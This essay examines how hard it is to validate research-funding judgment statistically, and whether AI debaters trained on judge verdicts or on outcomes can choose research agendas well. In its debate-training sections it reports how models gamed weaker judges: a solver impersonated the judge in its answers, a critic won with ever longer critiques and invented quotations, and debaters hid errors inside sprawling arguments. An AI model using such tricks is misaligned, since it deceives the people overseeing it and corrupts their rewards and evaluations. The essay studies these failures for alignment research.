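A funder can learn more from each failure by setting near-miss criteria, which describe what a promising failure would look like. For a drug project, the criterion might be that the drug reached its target in patients but did not cure them. Near misses are more common than hits, so they accumulate faster. They are useful only if people who get more near misses also get more hits, which may not be true. Suppose bold projects have a 5% chance of a hit and a 10% chance of a near miss, while modest projects have a 0.5% chance of a hit and a 60% chance of a near miss. A funder graded on near misses will choose modest projects and get a tenth as many hits as it would from bold ones.

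None of these checks covers the projects a funder turned down. The venture capital firm Bessemer publishes an "anti-portfolio" of companies it could have invested in but didn't, including Apple and Google. Nielsen and Qiu want every science funder to do the same. Good Science Project's *Why Science Funders Should Try to Learn from Past Experience* (2023) also argues that funders should study the good work they passed over. Such a list can include only projects that somebody else paid for. It also has to be compared with the total number of rejections, since one miss like Google in 100 rejections is very different from one in 100,000.

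### Why a debater would learn to play safe

People who distribute research money already have reasons to avoid long shots. Good Science Project describes how Senator William Proxmire gave 168 "Golden Fleece Awards" between 1975 and 1988 to publicly funded research he found ridiculous. Nielsen and Qiu contrast programme managers with venture capitalists, who own part of what they back and so gain enormously from being early. A programme manager who backs a strange idea early risks looking foolish and gets little reward if it works.

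A training algorithm can create the same incentive. Suppose an AI debater chooses which research agenda to propose, and the laboratory funds the agenda that wins the debate. Each agenda costs 1. A safe agenda has a 90% chance of returning 2, and a long shot has a 5% chance of returning 100. The long shot returns 5 on average and the safe agenda 1.8, so the laboratory would like the debater to argue for the long shot.

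If the reward is 1 when the funded agenda succeeds and 0 when it fails, the debater earns 0.90 on average by arguing for the safe agenda and 0.05 by arguing for the long shot. Training will therefore push it towards safe agendas, and it will become good at arguing for them. The judge may then never hear a competent case for a long shot.

Setting the reward equal to the payoff puts long shots ahead of safe agendas, as it should, because the debater then earns 5 on average from long shots and 1.8 from safe agendas. But 95% of its long shots still earn nothing, and after 20 of them there is a 36% chance that none has paid off. If none has, the debater's experience suggests that long shots are worthless and that it should stop proposing them. Once it stops, it gets no more evidence about them, so the mistake may last.

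When a long shot pays off, the reward of 100 creates a different problem. In the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, the model changes in proportion to the reward, so one such success changes the debater 50 times as much as a success with a safe agenda. The algorithm doesn't identify which of the debater's sentences deserved the credit, so if that debate happened to include a historical analogy, the debater may learn to use historical analogies.

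Developers often cap very large rewards to keep training stable. A cap of 10 here would cut the average reward for a long shot to 0.5, and the debater would go back to proposing safe agendas.

Rewarding results also requires someone to decide how much a success was worth. If the evaluators valued the long shot's success at 35 instead of 100, its average reward would be 1.75, slightly less than the safe agenda's. Recording only success or failure avoids this valuation, but then a cure for a disease earns the same reward as a minor improvement to a laboratory instrument.

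## How many decisions it takes to validate judgment

Once a laboratory has agreed on what counts as a success, it can test its choosers by counting their successes. In the running example, a good chooser's picks succeed 10% of the time and an ordinary chooser's 5%. Twenty decisions each are too few to tell them apart reliably, because the good chooser has more successes only 61% of the time, while the two tie 21% of the time and the ordinary chooser is ahead 17% of the time.

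Statisticians work out how many decisions are enough using statistical power, the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of finding a difference between two choosers who are equally good.

### Deriving the number

Suppose each chooser makes n decisions. Luck moves both observed hit rates, and the typical size of the resulting error in the gap between them, called the standard error, is

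√[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / n] = √(0.1375 / n).

A test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed gap falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true gap 20% of the time. For 80% power, the true gap therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors wide. Setting 0.05 equal to 2.80 × √(0.1375 / n) gives

n = 2.80² × 0.1375 / 0.05² ≈ 430.

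At five resolved decisions a year, a chooser needs 86 years to reach the required 430. After 20 years, with 100 decisions each, the power is only about 27%. The required number grows with the inverse square of the gap between hit rates, so telling a 10% hit rate from 8% takes about 3,200 decisions per chooser.

A laboratory can act without meeting this standard. If it backs whichever chooser has more successes, and flips a coin when they tie, it needs about 39 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of backing the better one. That still takes eight years, and the laboratory will pick a winner even when the choosers are equally good.

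Judgment is much easier to validate on questions with known answers. Suppose a judge chooses between two answers, one of them correct. About 190 questions are enough to tell whether the judge is right 60% of the time or just guessing, and a language model can answer that many in minutes.

The number is smaller mainly because the developer already knows that guessing scores 50%, so luck affects only one record. If the laboratory knew that ordinary choosers succeed exactly 5% of the time, it would need only about 185 decisions from the other chooser. But hit rates vary between fields, and nobody has published the ordinary rate. Even 185 decisions would take 37 years.

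Even tests with quick answers can be too small. The TASTE benchmark of AI safety proposals has 92 pairs. If each pair counts as one case, a judge whose true accuracy is 60% would beat guessing at the 5% significance level only about 48% of the time. The models that did no better than chance on the benchmark may therefore have some research taste.

### Why the real number is larger

The calculation treats all successes as equal, but a few may be worth far more than the rest. Suppose nine successes in ten are worth 10 units and the tenth is worth 1,000. A laboratory that compares choosers by average value per decision then needs roughly 3,900 decisions from each, because the worse chooser may happen to get a large success, which is worth 100 ordinary ones.

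The formula gives no answer for some heavy-tailed distributions. If the probability of a payoff above x falls in proportion to x^(−1.5), the variance is infinite, and halving the error in an average takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four. With an exponent of −1.2, it takes 64 times as much. Comparing hit rates avoids this problem but ignores how much each success was worth.

Decisions that share a cause also provide less information than the same number of independent decisions. The effective sample size is the number of independent decisions that would be equally informative. For n decisions with a correlation of ρ between each pair, it is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

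In the earlier example of 20 bets that all relied on one assumption, the correlation between any two bets was only about 0.05, yet the 20 bets were worth only 10 independent ones. If the laboratory made 430 bets on that assumption, they would be worth about 18, and further bets could never raise the total above 19. The laboratory mostly learns from such a record whether the assumption was right.

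The person making the decisions may also leave before enough results arrive to validate their judgment. If an official makes five decisions a year and each agenda takes eight years, the last of 430 results arrives 94 years after the first decision. In a 30-year career, the official will see about 110 results before retiring, which gives a power of about 29%. AI models rarely stay in use for eight years. The laboratory could pool the records of successive versions, but that would measure their average quality, and the laboratory needs to know whether to trust the newest one.

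### Old forecasts

Forecasts are easier to score than research choices because scoring them doesn't require anyone to fund the alternative. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for records of forecasts made at least ten years ahead to learn how far Open Philanthropy could rely on its own long-range forecasts. He found it difficult to learn much from the records.

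Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One 1964 forecast was that by 2000 "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases will be available", which could mean one universal vaccine or several ordinary ones. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and researchers rarely had a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend, for judging how hard the questions were.

Muehlhauser also commissioned a study meant to include at least 400 old forecasts. It treated each forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985, and the study counted it as 13 years off because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

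He thought most of his colleagues' forecasts would be hard to score too, because they wrote them quickly and the things that mattered most to a grant were often nearly impossible to state precisely. Arguments for a research agenda have the same problem, since a claim such as "this will change how the field works" has no obvious test.

The most careful long-range records come from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts for political forecasts in the 1980s and 1990s. His 2005 results, as reproduced by Open Philanthropy, show that experts' probabilities were off by an average of about 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead and 16 points for those mostly three to five years ahead. Non-experts did about as well.

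Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored the forecasts that had taken up to 25 years to resolve. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. The score is the average squared error, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 0.25:

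| Years ahead | Nuclear weapons, experts | Nuclear weapons, others | Borders, experts | Borders, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The proliferation experts forecast clearly better than the others, even 25 years ahead. On average they gave a 72% chance to the changes that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the others. Experts on borders did not have this advantage.

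The result for nuclear weapons looks very strong statistically, because Tetlock and colleagues compared the two groups on 126 combinations of country, starting year and period. But only ten involved a country that went nuclear, and those ten came from three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan's 1998 tests account for five of the ten, and they followed India's tests the same year, so the two countries are not really independent either. The effective sample is therefore much smaller than 126, although the countries that didn't go nuclear provide some evidence too.

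Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose slow-changing questions to give forecasters a fair chance, that the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, and that the study had only a single run of history to score against. The proliferation experts gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, against 13% from the others, and scored better because there was no war. One war in those ten years would have reversed the ranking, giving the experts an average error of 0.85, against 0.73 for the others.

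A newer test has more forecasters but has run for less time. In 2022, 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions, made predictions about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast of the whole group was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

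The four AI results also show how errors on different questions can share a cause. AI systems scored higher than expected on three tests and won a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given these results an average probability of 9.7%. Their four errors may be closer to a single mistake about the speed of AI progress.

### Fund managers and chief executives

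Skill is hard to separate from luck even in investing, where thousands of funds publish their returns and the market provides a benchmark. Suppose a manager beats the benchmark by 1 percentage point a year on average, and luck typically moves the annual result by 5 points. By the same reasoning as before, an investor needs (2.80 × 5 / 1)², or about 196 years of returns, to have an 80% chance of detecting the manager's skill. Checking the returns every month doesn't help, because the average depends only on the fund's starting and ending values.

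With so many funds, researchers can instead test whether the best records are better than luck would produce. They subtract each fund's estimated advantage from its returns, so that no fund shows any skill in the adjusted data. They then repeatedly draw months at random from these returns to see how well the top funds do by luck alone. If the real top funds do better than that, some managers probably have skill.

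Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, concluded from such simulations that few funds earn enough to cover their costs. After adding back expenses, they found signs of skill among the very best funds and of negative skill among the very worst. They expected a portfolio of low-cost index funds to do about as well as the top 3% of active funds, according to Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance*. Four years earlier, Kosowski and colleagues had found, using similar data and a similar method, that a substantial fraction of funds beat the market.

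Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tried both methods on simulated funds whose skill they had set. Kosowski's test found skill far too often when there was none. Fama and French's had too little power to detect skilled funds, largely because it included funds with as few as eight months of returns. After correcting it, Harvey and Liu got an answer between the two original results. Researchers had disagreed about whether skill was common, partly because one test lacked power, even though they had a public benchmark and decades of monthly data. A research funder has much less data and no benchmark.

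Chief executives are harder to assess because each runs only one or two companies. Suppose a company's profits vary purely by chance and it changes its chief executive every five years. Average profits will still differ between chief executives, and about a fifth of the year-to-year variation will seem to be due to them. Markus Fitza raised this objection in 2014 to studies that measured the effect of chief executives on performance. A laboratory that changes its research director every five years could likewise mistake chance variation for the director's effect.

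### Ways to need fewer decisions

Comparing two choosers on the same options can reduce the number of decisions needed to tell them apart. Suppose a good chooser and an ordinary one pick the same agenda 60% of the time, and these shared picks succeed 6% of the time. When they disagree, the good chooser's picks succeed 16% of the time and the ordinary chooser's 3.5%. Their overall hit rates are still 10% and 5%, but the shared picks cannot create a gap between them, so about 220 decisions are enough instead of 430. This works only if the laboratory funds both agendas and supports them equally whenever the choosers disagree. If the choosers rarely agree and their agendas have nothing in common, comparing them on the same options saves almost no decisions.

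Another option is to pool decisions from many institutions. If 86 laboratories followed an AI judge and another 86 followed their usual process, and each made five decisions in a year, each group would have 430 decisions. They would then wait eight years for the results. The laboratories would have to agree on what counts as a success, and they could not choose for themselves whether to use the judge. Ideally, a lottery would assign them.

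Pooling also assumes that the laboratories' decisions are independent, which is doubtful when one model advises everyone. If the model overrates a certain kind of research, all 86 laboratories will make the same mistake, whereas different human advisers would make some different ones. The result would also concern a model that nobody used any more, though it might still be evidence about the training method.

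Graded outcomes can help because a yes-or-no result discards information. In the running example, the two choosers' yes-or-no results differ by about 0.19 standard deviations. If evaluators instead graded every agenda from 0 to 10, and the good chooser's agendas scored 0.4 standard deviations higher on average, about 98 agendas per chooser would be enough. But the grades have to reflect what the laboratory values. Giving credit for near misses could lead a funder to prefer modest projects, and grading total value would make the outcomes heavy-tailed again.

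A laboratory could get many more cases by scoring the smaller claims inside an argument. A debater arguing for agenda X might predict that a rival group will publish within a year or that a new instrument will reach a stated precision. If each of five annual debates produced ten such predictions, the laboratory would have 50 cases a year and reach 190 in about four years. But predictions from the same debate tend to be right or wrong together. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, ten predictions provide about as much information as 3.6 independent ones, and reaching the equivalent of 190 independent cases would take more than ten years.

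Debaters could also fill their arguments with easy predictions. Muehlhauser's example is a forecast that the world's population will be above 5 billion in ten years. To correct for this, the laboratory would have to score each prediction against a simple baseline or have both debaters forecast the same list. Even then, a debater could be right about nine details and wrong about the one the whole agenda depends on.

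### Skill on quick questions

Scoring people or models on small claims that resolve quickly is useful only if the ones that score well are also good at choosing research directions. That skill may not carry over, and there is little evidence either way.

The best short-term records come from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, where most forecasts looked one to six months ahead. According to a chart published by Open Philanthropy, the project's superforecasters were about as accurate 375 days before a question closed as 125 days before, while ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at 375 days. This suggests that good forecasters lose accuracy slowly over a year, but it can't show how accurate they are over ten years.

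In Tetlock's longer study, the proliferation experts' early advantage lasted for 25 years. The questions were the same at each horizon, so the study shows that skill can last within one subject, but not that someone who is good at predicting next year's benchmark scores can tell which agenda will matter in fifteen years.

In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, and the Forecasting Research Institute can't yet say whether the accurate forecasters are also right about the long term. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, barely changed either side's views. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes scoring forecasters partly on how well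 they predict one another's judgments, which gives a score without waiting for the outcome.

Testing directly whether short-term accuracy predicts long-term skill would take long-run results, which are mostly luck. Suppose the true correlation between the two is 0.3. If researchers could measure long-term skill perfectly, they would need about 85 people to detect it. But if only a tenth of the variation in long-term scores came from skill, the observed correlation would shrink to about 0.09, and they would need about 870 people. The 2022 tournament had 169, and its next group of questions resolves in 2030.

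## Training debaters on the judge's immediate verdict

A laboratory can train its debaters on the judge's verdicts instead of waiting for the outcomes of its decisions. At five decisions a year, the laboratory would need 86 years to collect 430 outcomes, but a language model can judge 430 debates in an afternoon. The debates can also be about invented decisions, as long as these resemble real ones.

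The judge can also assess an agenda that nobody tries. It compares agendas X and Y before anyone has funded either, so the comparison doesn't depend on X's team, budget or luck, or on the extra support X gets for being chosen. One verdict may be more informative about a choice than one outcome, since the outcome is mostly luck when few agendas succeed.

For the untried agenda, though, a verdict is only the judge's estimate of how that agenda would have gone. A judge that underrates some kind of research gets no more correction than a funding committee with the same bias, and the debaters receive thousands of verdicts against that research. A judge that learned about research from papers and histories may well have such biases, because most failed directions left no record.

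### How the training works

At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on a weaker judge's verdicts. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's ratings serve as another's reward.) Their debates have a solver and a critic instead of two advocates, and one model plays both roles:

1. The solver receives a mathematics problem, reasons in private and writes a solution.
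2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and votes on whether the solver's final answer is correct. It votes eight times, because its answers vary.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes go to the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.
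5. The training algorithm changes the model to make highly rewarded solutions and critiques more likely. The judge never changes.

To work out how much a turn contributed to the verdict, the algorithm picks one at random, keeps everything before it fixed, and has the model write several versions of it. Suppose four critiques of the same solution score 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. The differences come from the critiques and the judge's inconsistency, and training makes critiques like the fourth more likely. Each score applies to a whole critique, so it doesn't show which sentence worked.

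A laboratory could use almost the same loop for research directions. The solver would propose agenda X and argue for it, the critic would attack the proposal, and the judge would vote. The model would learn from the votes the same day, and nothing in the loop would depend on whether X works.

### Solvers and critics in mathematics

Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

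They compared debate with two other sources of reward, the judge without a critic and the true answers. They used the true answers only to measure progress, except in the run that used them as the reward.

| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge and critic | 4 | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
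| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher. They note that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the 2-point gain small and the stable accuracy more important.

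Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments in which it pretended to be the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions did this when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's verdicts also became less and less accurate, whereas with a critic their accuracy stayed about the same for much longer.

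But critics can hack the judge too. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that in early runs with no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every debate because the judge favoured longer text. The solver's accuracy collapsed. Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. However, a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error, and an agenda's weakness may take longer to explain than a mistake in algebra.

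The limit did not make the critic honest. One version of its instructions asked it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward went up only when the judge rejected them, so it learned to attack almost everything. With an even weaker judge, it made up quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge.

Three of the side experiments are relevant to choosing research directions. In one, the judge compared two solutions, with no critic, and the winner got the reward. The model learned to hack this judge faster than a judge that rated solutions one at a time. The test was preliminary, but it suggests that asking a judge to choose between two options won't by itself protect against hacking.

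Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to reward the critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could be trained to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. A critic may therefore be able to identify a weak research agenda and still fail to convince the judge.

They also trained models on a fifth of the problems. Skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics, perhaps because a judge has similar weaknesses across questions. A trick that makes one research agenda sound promising could also work for many others.

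### Other attempts at training

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in which a proposer and a critic argued about mathematics before a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious attacks. Kenton and colleagues think these results differ from their own partly because Wells's model had nearly mastered its easier problems before training and so had less left to learn.

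A proposer can improve even while the judge gets worse. Suppose the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones. The judge is wrong about most correct solutions, but it is still three times as likely to accept a correct solution as an incorrect one, so the proposer gets more reward by being correct. A proposer can therefore learn something about research from a harsh or unreliable judge, as long as the judge accepts good agendas more often than bad ones. If the judge instead accepts 30% of good but unfashionable agendas and 40% of poor but fashionable ones, the proposer will learn to propose fashionable agendas.

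Two years earlier, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) had trained debaters on questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a model to persuade the judge with no opponent did not improve accuracy.

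The gain came mainly from quotation. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words as before, which gave the judge more of the story to go on. Debate's inventors had hoped that refutation would help the judge, but it added little. Judges were right 77% of the time after a debate, and 75% of the time after reading a case for each side written without sight of the other. A debater predicting whether a research agenda will succeed has no such text to quote.

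*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on code and logic problems. Debate improved the reward only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening position, and rebuttals made no difference. In the TASTE benchmark of research proposals, only one model clearly beat chance. If critics and judges both do little better than chance at judging research directions, debate may add very little.

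### Training without an answer key

All these researchers had known answers to check against. Kenton et al. and Wells et al. used mathematics problems, Arnesen et al. used a reading test, and Elasky et al. used code and logic problems. A laboratory that trains debaters on research directions has only the judge's verdicts, so it can't measure whether the judge is becoming less accurate or tell which version of the model was best.

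In the runs without a critic, someone who saw only the reward would have thought the model was improving throughout its decline. The reward is even less informative in a debate, because the solver's and critic's rewards always add up to 1. Each can learn new tricks while their average stays the same.

Kenton and colleagues pitted versions of the model from different stages of training against each other to see whether it was still improving. Both players seemed to stop improving by about 40% of the way through training. A laboratory that ran the same test on debates about research would learn only whether its debaters were getting better at winning.

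Anyone who reads the transcripts can spot some hacking without an answer key, such as a solver pretending to be the judge, a critic that always wins, or an invented quotation. A laboratory could also have a second judge score the same models, as Arnesen and colleagues did. The models' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 after debate training, but only 0.51 after training in one-sided persuasion, without an opponent. The persuasion-trained models had apparently learned what swayed one particular judge. But two judges trained on much the same text may share a mistake about research, and a debater that exploits it will do well with both.

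### When honest argument should win

With no answer key, the laboratory has to rely on the argument that honest debaters will beat dishonest ones. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, used a simple model to work out when this is true. In the model, the world is a list of facts, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. Each debater gives an answer and then reveals one fact per turn. A debater is penalised for the distance between its own answer and the judge's final belief, and rewarded for the distance between its opponent's answer and that belief.

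The model generously assumes that both debaters know all the facts, and that the judge starts with correct probabilities and updates them correctly. It also assumes the judge can check any single fact, so debaters gain nothing by lying about one. If each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, the true answer wins, because either debater can reveal all of those facts without the other's help. If the debate is even one turn too short, the error can be as large as possible.

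Kovařík and Carey describe several kinds of question that make short debates go wrong. Some are unfair because one side has more to prove. Suppose an agenda will succeed only if five claims are true. All five are, but the judge initially gives each a 50% chance. With three turns, the honest debater can establish three of them, which raises the judge's estimate for the agenda only to 25%, and the opponent wins by not mentioning the other two.

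A debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The honest debater then has to spend one or more turns explaining the solution, and the judge may run out of patience. In other debates, each new fact reverses the judge's opinion, so whoever speaks last wins.

This suggests a test that doesn't need correct answers. Kovařík and Carey write that if swapping the order of the speakers changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had models debate 145 moral and other contested questions with no correct answers. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models, so those debates would fail the test.

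A debate can pass the test and still mislead the judge. Suppose three strong points favour X, each doubling its odds, and 20 weak points favour Y, each multiplying its odds by 1.2. If the points are all independent and the judge starts at even odds, a judge who heard everything would give X a 17% chance of being the better choice. In a debate with three turns each, the judge hears all three points for X but only three of the 20 for Y, and gives X an 82% chance. The order of the speakers makes no difference.

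### Arguments too large to check

Longer debates would help with these cases, but some arguments are too large for any practical debate. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes "obfuscated arguments", a problem Beth Barnes raised in 2020. A dishonest debater breaks a claim into smaller claims and hides the error in one that is easy to write but extremely hard to refute. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to show the judge where the argument fails.

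In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a different game to deal with this. A prover splits its claim into parts, and an estimator gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then picks the part where it thinks the estimator is most wrong, and the game continues with that part until it reaches a claim simple enough to check. Because the estimator gives every part a probability, the prover gains nothing by hiding an error in one of them. In theory, an honest prover earns a positive reward on average, and a dishonest one earns a negative reward if the estimator's probabilities are accurate.

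Guan and Hou tried to train language models to play this game on reading questions. A stronger model checked the final claims, so the players had something close to correct answers to learn from. The estimator still showed no consistent improvement. The prover hardly changed, and it often split claims into parts that had little to do with them.

Guan and Hou say the failure doesn't refute the theory. They attribute it to the gap between what the rules reward and what training can teach, but they also used small models and short debates, so a larger experiment might succeed. Their result does show that a proof about perfect players doesn't guarantee that training will produce them.

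### Debates that end in forecasts

A debater for X might claim that the agenda will produce a working treatment by year ten. If challenged, it can split this into claims that the drug will reach its target, that patients will tolerate it and that a trial will recruit enough of them. It can split those claims further, but the parts are still forecasts that nobody can test until long after the verdict. In a debate about counting primes, by contrast, the splitting ends at a number that the judge can test.

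Kovařík and Carey's assumptions therefore fail for the claims that matter most. The judge can't check a forecast, so a debater can exaggerate it without an immediate penalty. The debaters don't know the answer either. If one model argues both sides and overrates X, the critic may not know the real reason to reject it. The critic can invent an objection, but a judge who rejects X because of it would be right only by luck.

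The guarantee for the game with the estimator also requires that small errors in the probabilities of the parts don't greatly change the probability of the whole. But in the earlier example of an eight-year agenda, overrating each year's chance of going well by six points doubled the agenda's apparent chance of success, and an error of that size is hard to notice in any one forecast.

A debate can still help with claims about the present. A critic can show that a dataset doesn't exist, that another group tried the same method and failed, or that the budget leaves out an expensive instrument. This could easily save a laboratory from a bad choice. But the judge still has to decide how much each fact changes the odds, and its prior opinions may influence that decision more than the debaters' arguments do.

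In debates run by Carro and colleagues, about 85% of the time the judge chose the same side of a question regardless of which models argued and which side each took. The researchers think the judge's prior beliefs explain much of this, although some questions may have had a better side. A debater trained on such a judge's verdicts could get more reward by learning which agendas the judge favors than by learning which ones succeed.

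Debaters may already tend to do this before training. When Carro and colleagues told models that the judge held views opposed to their own, the models often chose to defend the judge's supposed position. (The actual judge had instructions to be objective.) But the models were more persuasive when they argued for what they had said they believed. This gives some support to the idea that honesty helps a debater win even on questions without correct answers, though a debater can sincerely believe in a poor agenda.

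Rewarding a verdict on forecasts is therefore a form of foresight approval, since the reward is the judge's present opinion of long-run value.

### The case for training anyway

Brown-Cohen and Kenton's best reply is that developers have no other practical way to reward models for many important tasks, including open-ended research. They expect developers to use AI judges for these tasks whether or not debate is available. Debate should therefore be compared with a judge alone, and it did better in their mathematics experiments.

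This reply also addresses the lack of an answer key. If accuracy levels off during debate training instead of falling, the laboratory doesn't need to know when to stop. It can train for a long time and use the final model, even if it never finds out how accurate that model is.

So far, however, the evidence for this stability comes from mathematics, with word limits that the researchers added after seeing training fail. If a critic won nearly every debate about research, a laboratory could notice and limit its words in the same way. A critic that had become slightly too good at attacking unfamiliar ideas would be much harder to notice. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether debate's benefits transfer to tasks without checkable answers.

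Brown-Cohen and Kenton also accept that the critic may lie. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who makes the strongest possible case whatever the facts. After training, they keep only the solver's first answer, so the critic's lies matter only if they make that answer worse. In mathematics, the best protection against a hostile critic is usually a correct and complete solution.

Modest research proposals may be the easiest to defend. A critic can truthfully say that a high-risk proposal will probably fail, and it will find more to attack in a plan that depends on eight uncertain steps than in a small extension of existing work. Unless the judge gives enough weight to the size of the possible benefit, the proposer will learn to suggest safe agendas.

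For tasks without known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for ground truth. If the two judges increasingly disagreed, the laboratory would have reason to suspect hacking. This would probably catch tricks that work only on weaker judges, such as long critiques and invented quotations. But it would miss any mistake both judges make, and a judge that is better at mathematics isn't necessarily better at choosing research agendas.

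People would still design the rules and audit the results. An auditor can check whether the debaters made up facts or manipulated the judge. But to check whether the judge was right to prefer X, the auditor has to make the same forecast, with the same lack of evidence about how either agenda will turn out.

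## Training debaters on eventual research outcomes

A second judge can catch only the mistakes it doesn't share with the first. Research outcomes provide a different check because a debater's arguments can't change whether a drug works. A laboratory could train debaters on outcomes by waiting for the results of its own decisions, by replaying past decisions while hiding what happened afterwards, or by training a model to predict outcomes and using its predictions as the reward.

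Nobody appears to have trained debaters in any of these ways, but several groups have come close by training models to judge or propose research ideas.

### One outcome against one verdict

Suppose half of a laboratory's choices are right, and that agendas succeed 10% of the time after a right choice and 5% of the time after a wrong one. The correlation between success and having chosen rightly is then

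(0.10 − 0.05) / (2 × √(0.075 × 0.925)) ≈ 0.09,

where 0.075 is the average hit rate. A judge who is right 65% of the time approves 65% of the right choices and 35% of the wrong ones. The same formula gives (0.65 − 0.35) / (2 × √(0.5 × 0.5)) = 0.30.

The information in a label grows roughly with the square of its correlation. The squares are about 0.009 for an outcome and 0.09 for a verdict, so one verdict carries about as much information as ten outcomes. A laboratory making five decisions a year would need 200 years of outcomes to match the information in 100 verdicts.

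The 65% is an assumption and may be generous. The best model in the TASTE benchmark scored 60% on agreement with researchers' preferences. At 60%, a verdict is worth four or five outcomes.

The comparison also changes once training starts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, calls an error random if, given whether the response is right, it doesn't depend on the question or the response. It calls an error systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger only systematic errors. Many of a judge's errors are systematic because they depend on how a proposal is written, which a debater controls. Debaters have less opportunity to exploit the noise in outcomes, since much of it is luck.

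For example, suppose that mentioning a famous precedent gets any proposal approved 90% of the time. A debater with a poor agenda can raise its chance of approval from 35% to 65% by switching to a good agenda, or to 90% by mentioning the precedent. Once every debater mentions it, the judge approves good and poor agendas equally often, and the verdict's correlation with a right choice falls from 0.30 to zero, while the outcome's correlation remains 0.09.

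A verdict becomes less informative than an outcome when the judge's accuracy drops below about 55%. Whether this happens depends on how fast training reduces the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues tracked their judges with the same correlation. When they deliberately weakened the judge, they found that how fast it gets worse may matter more for keeping the solver accurate than how good it is at the start.

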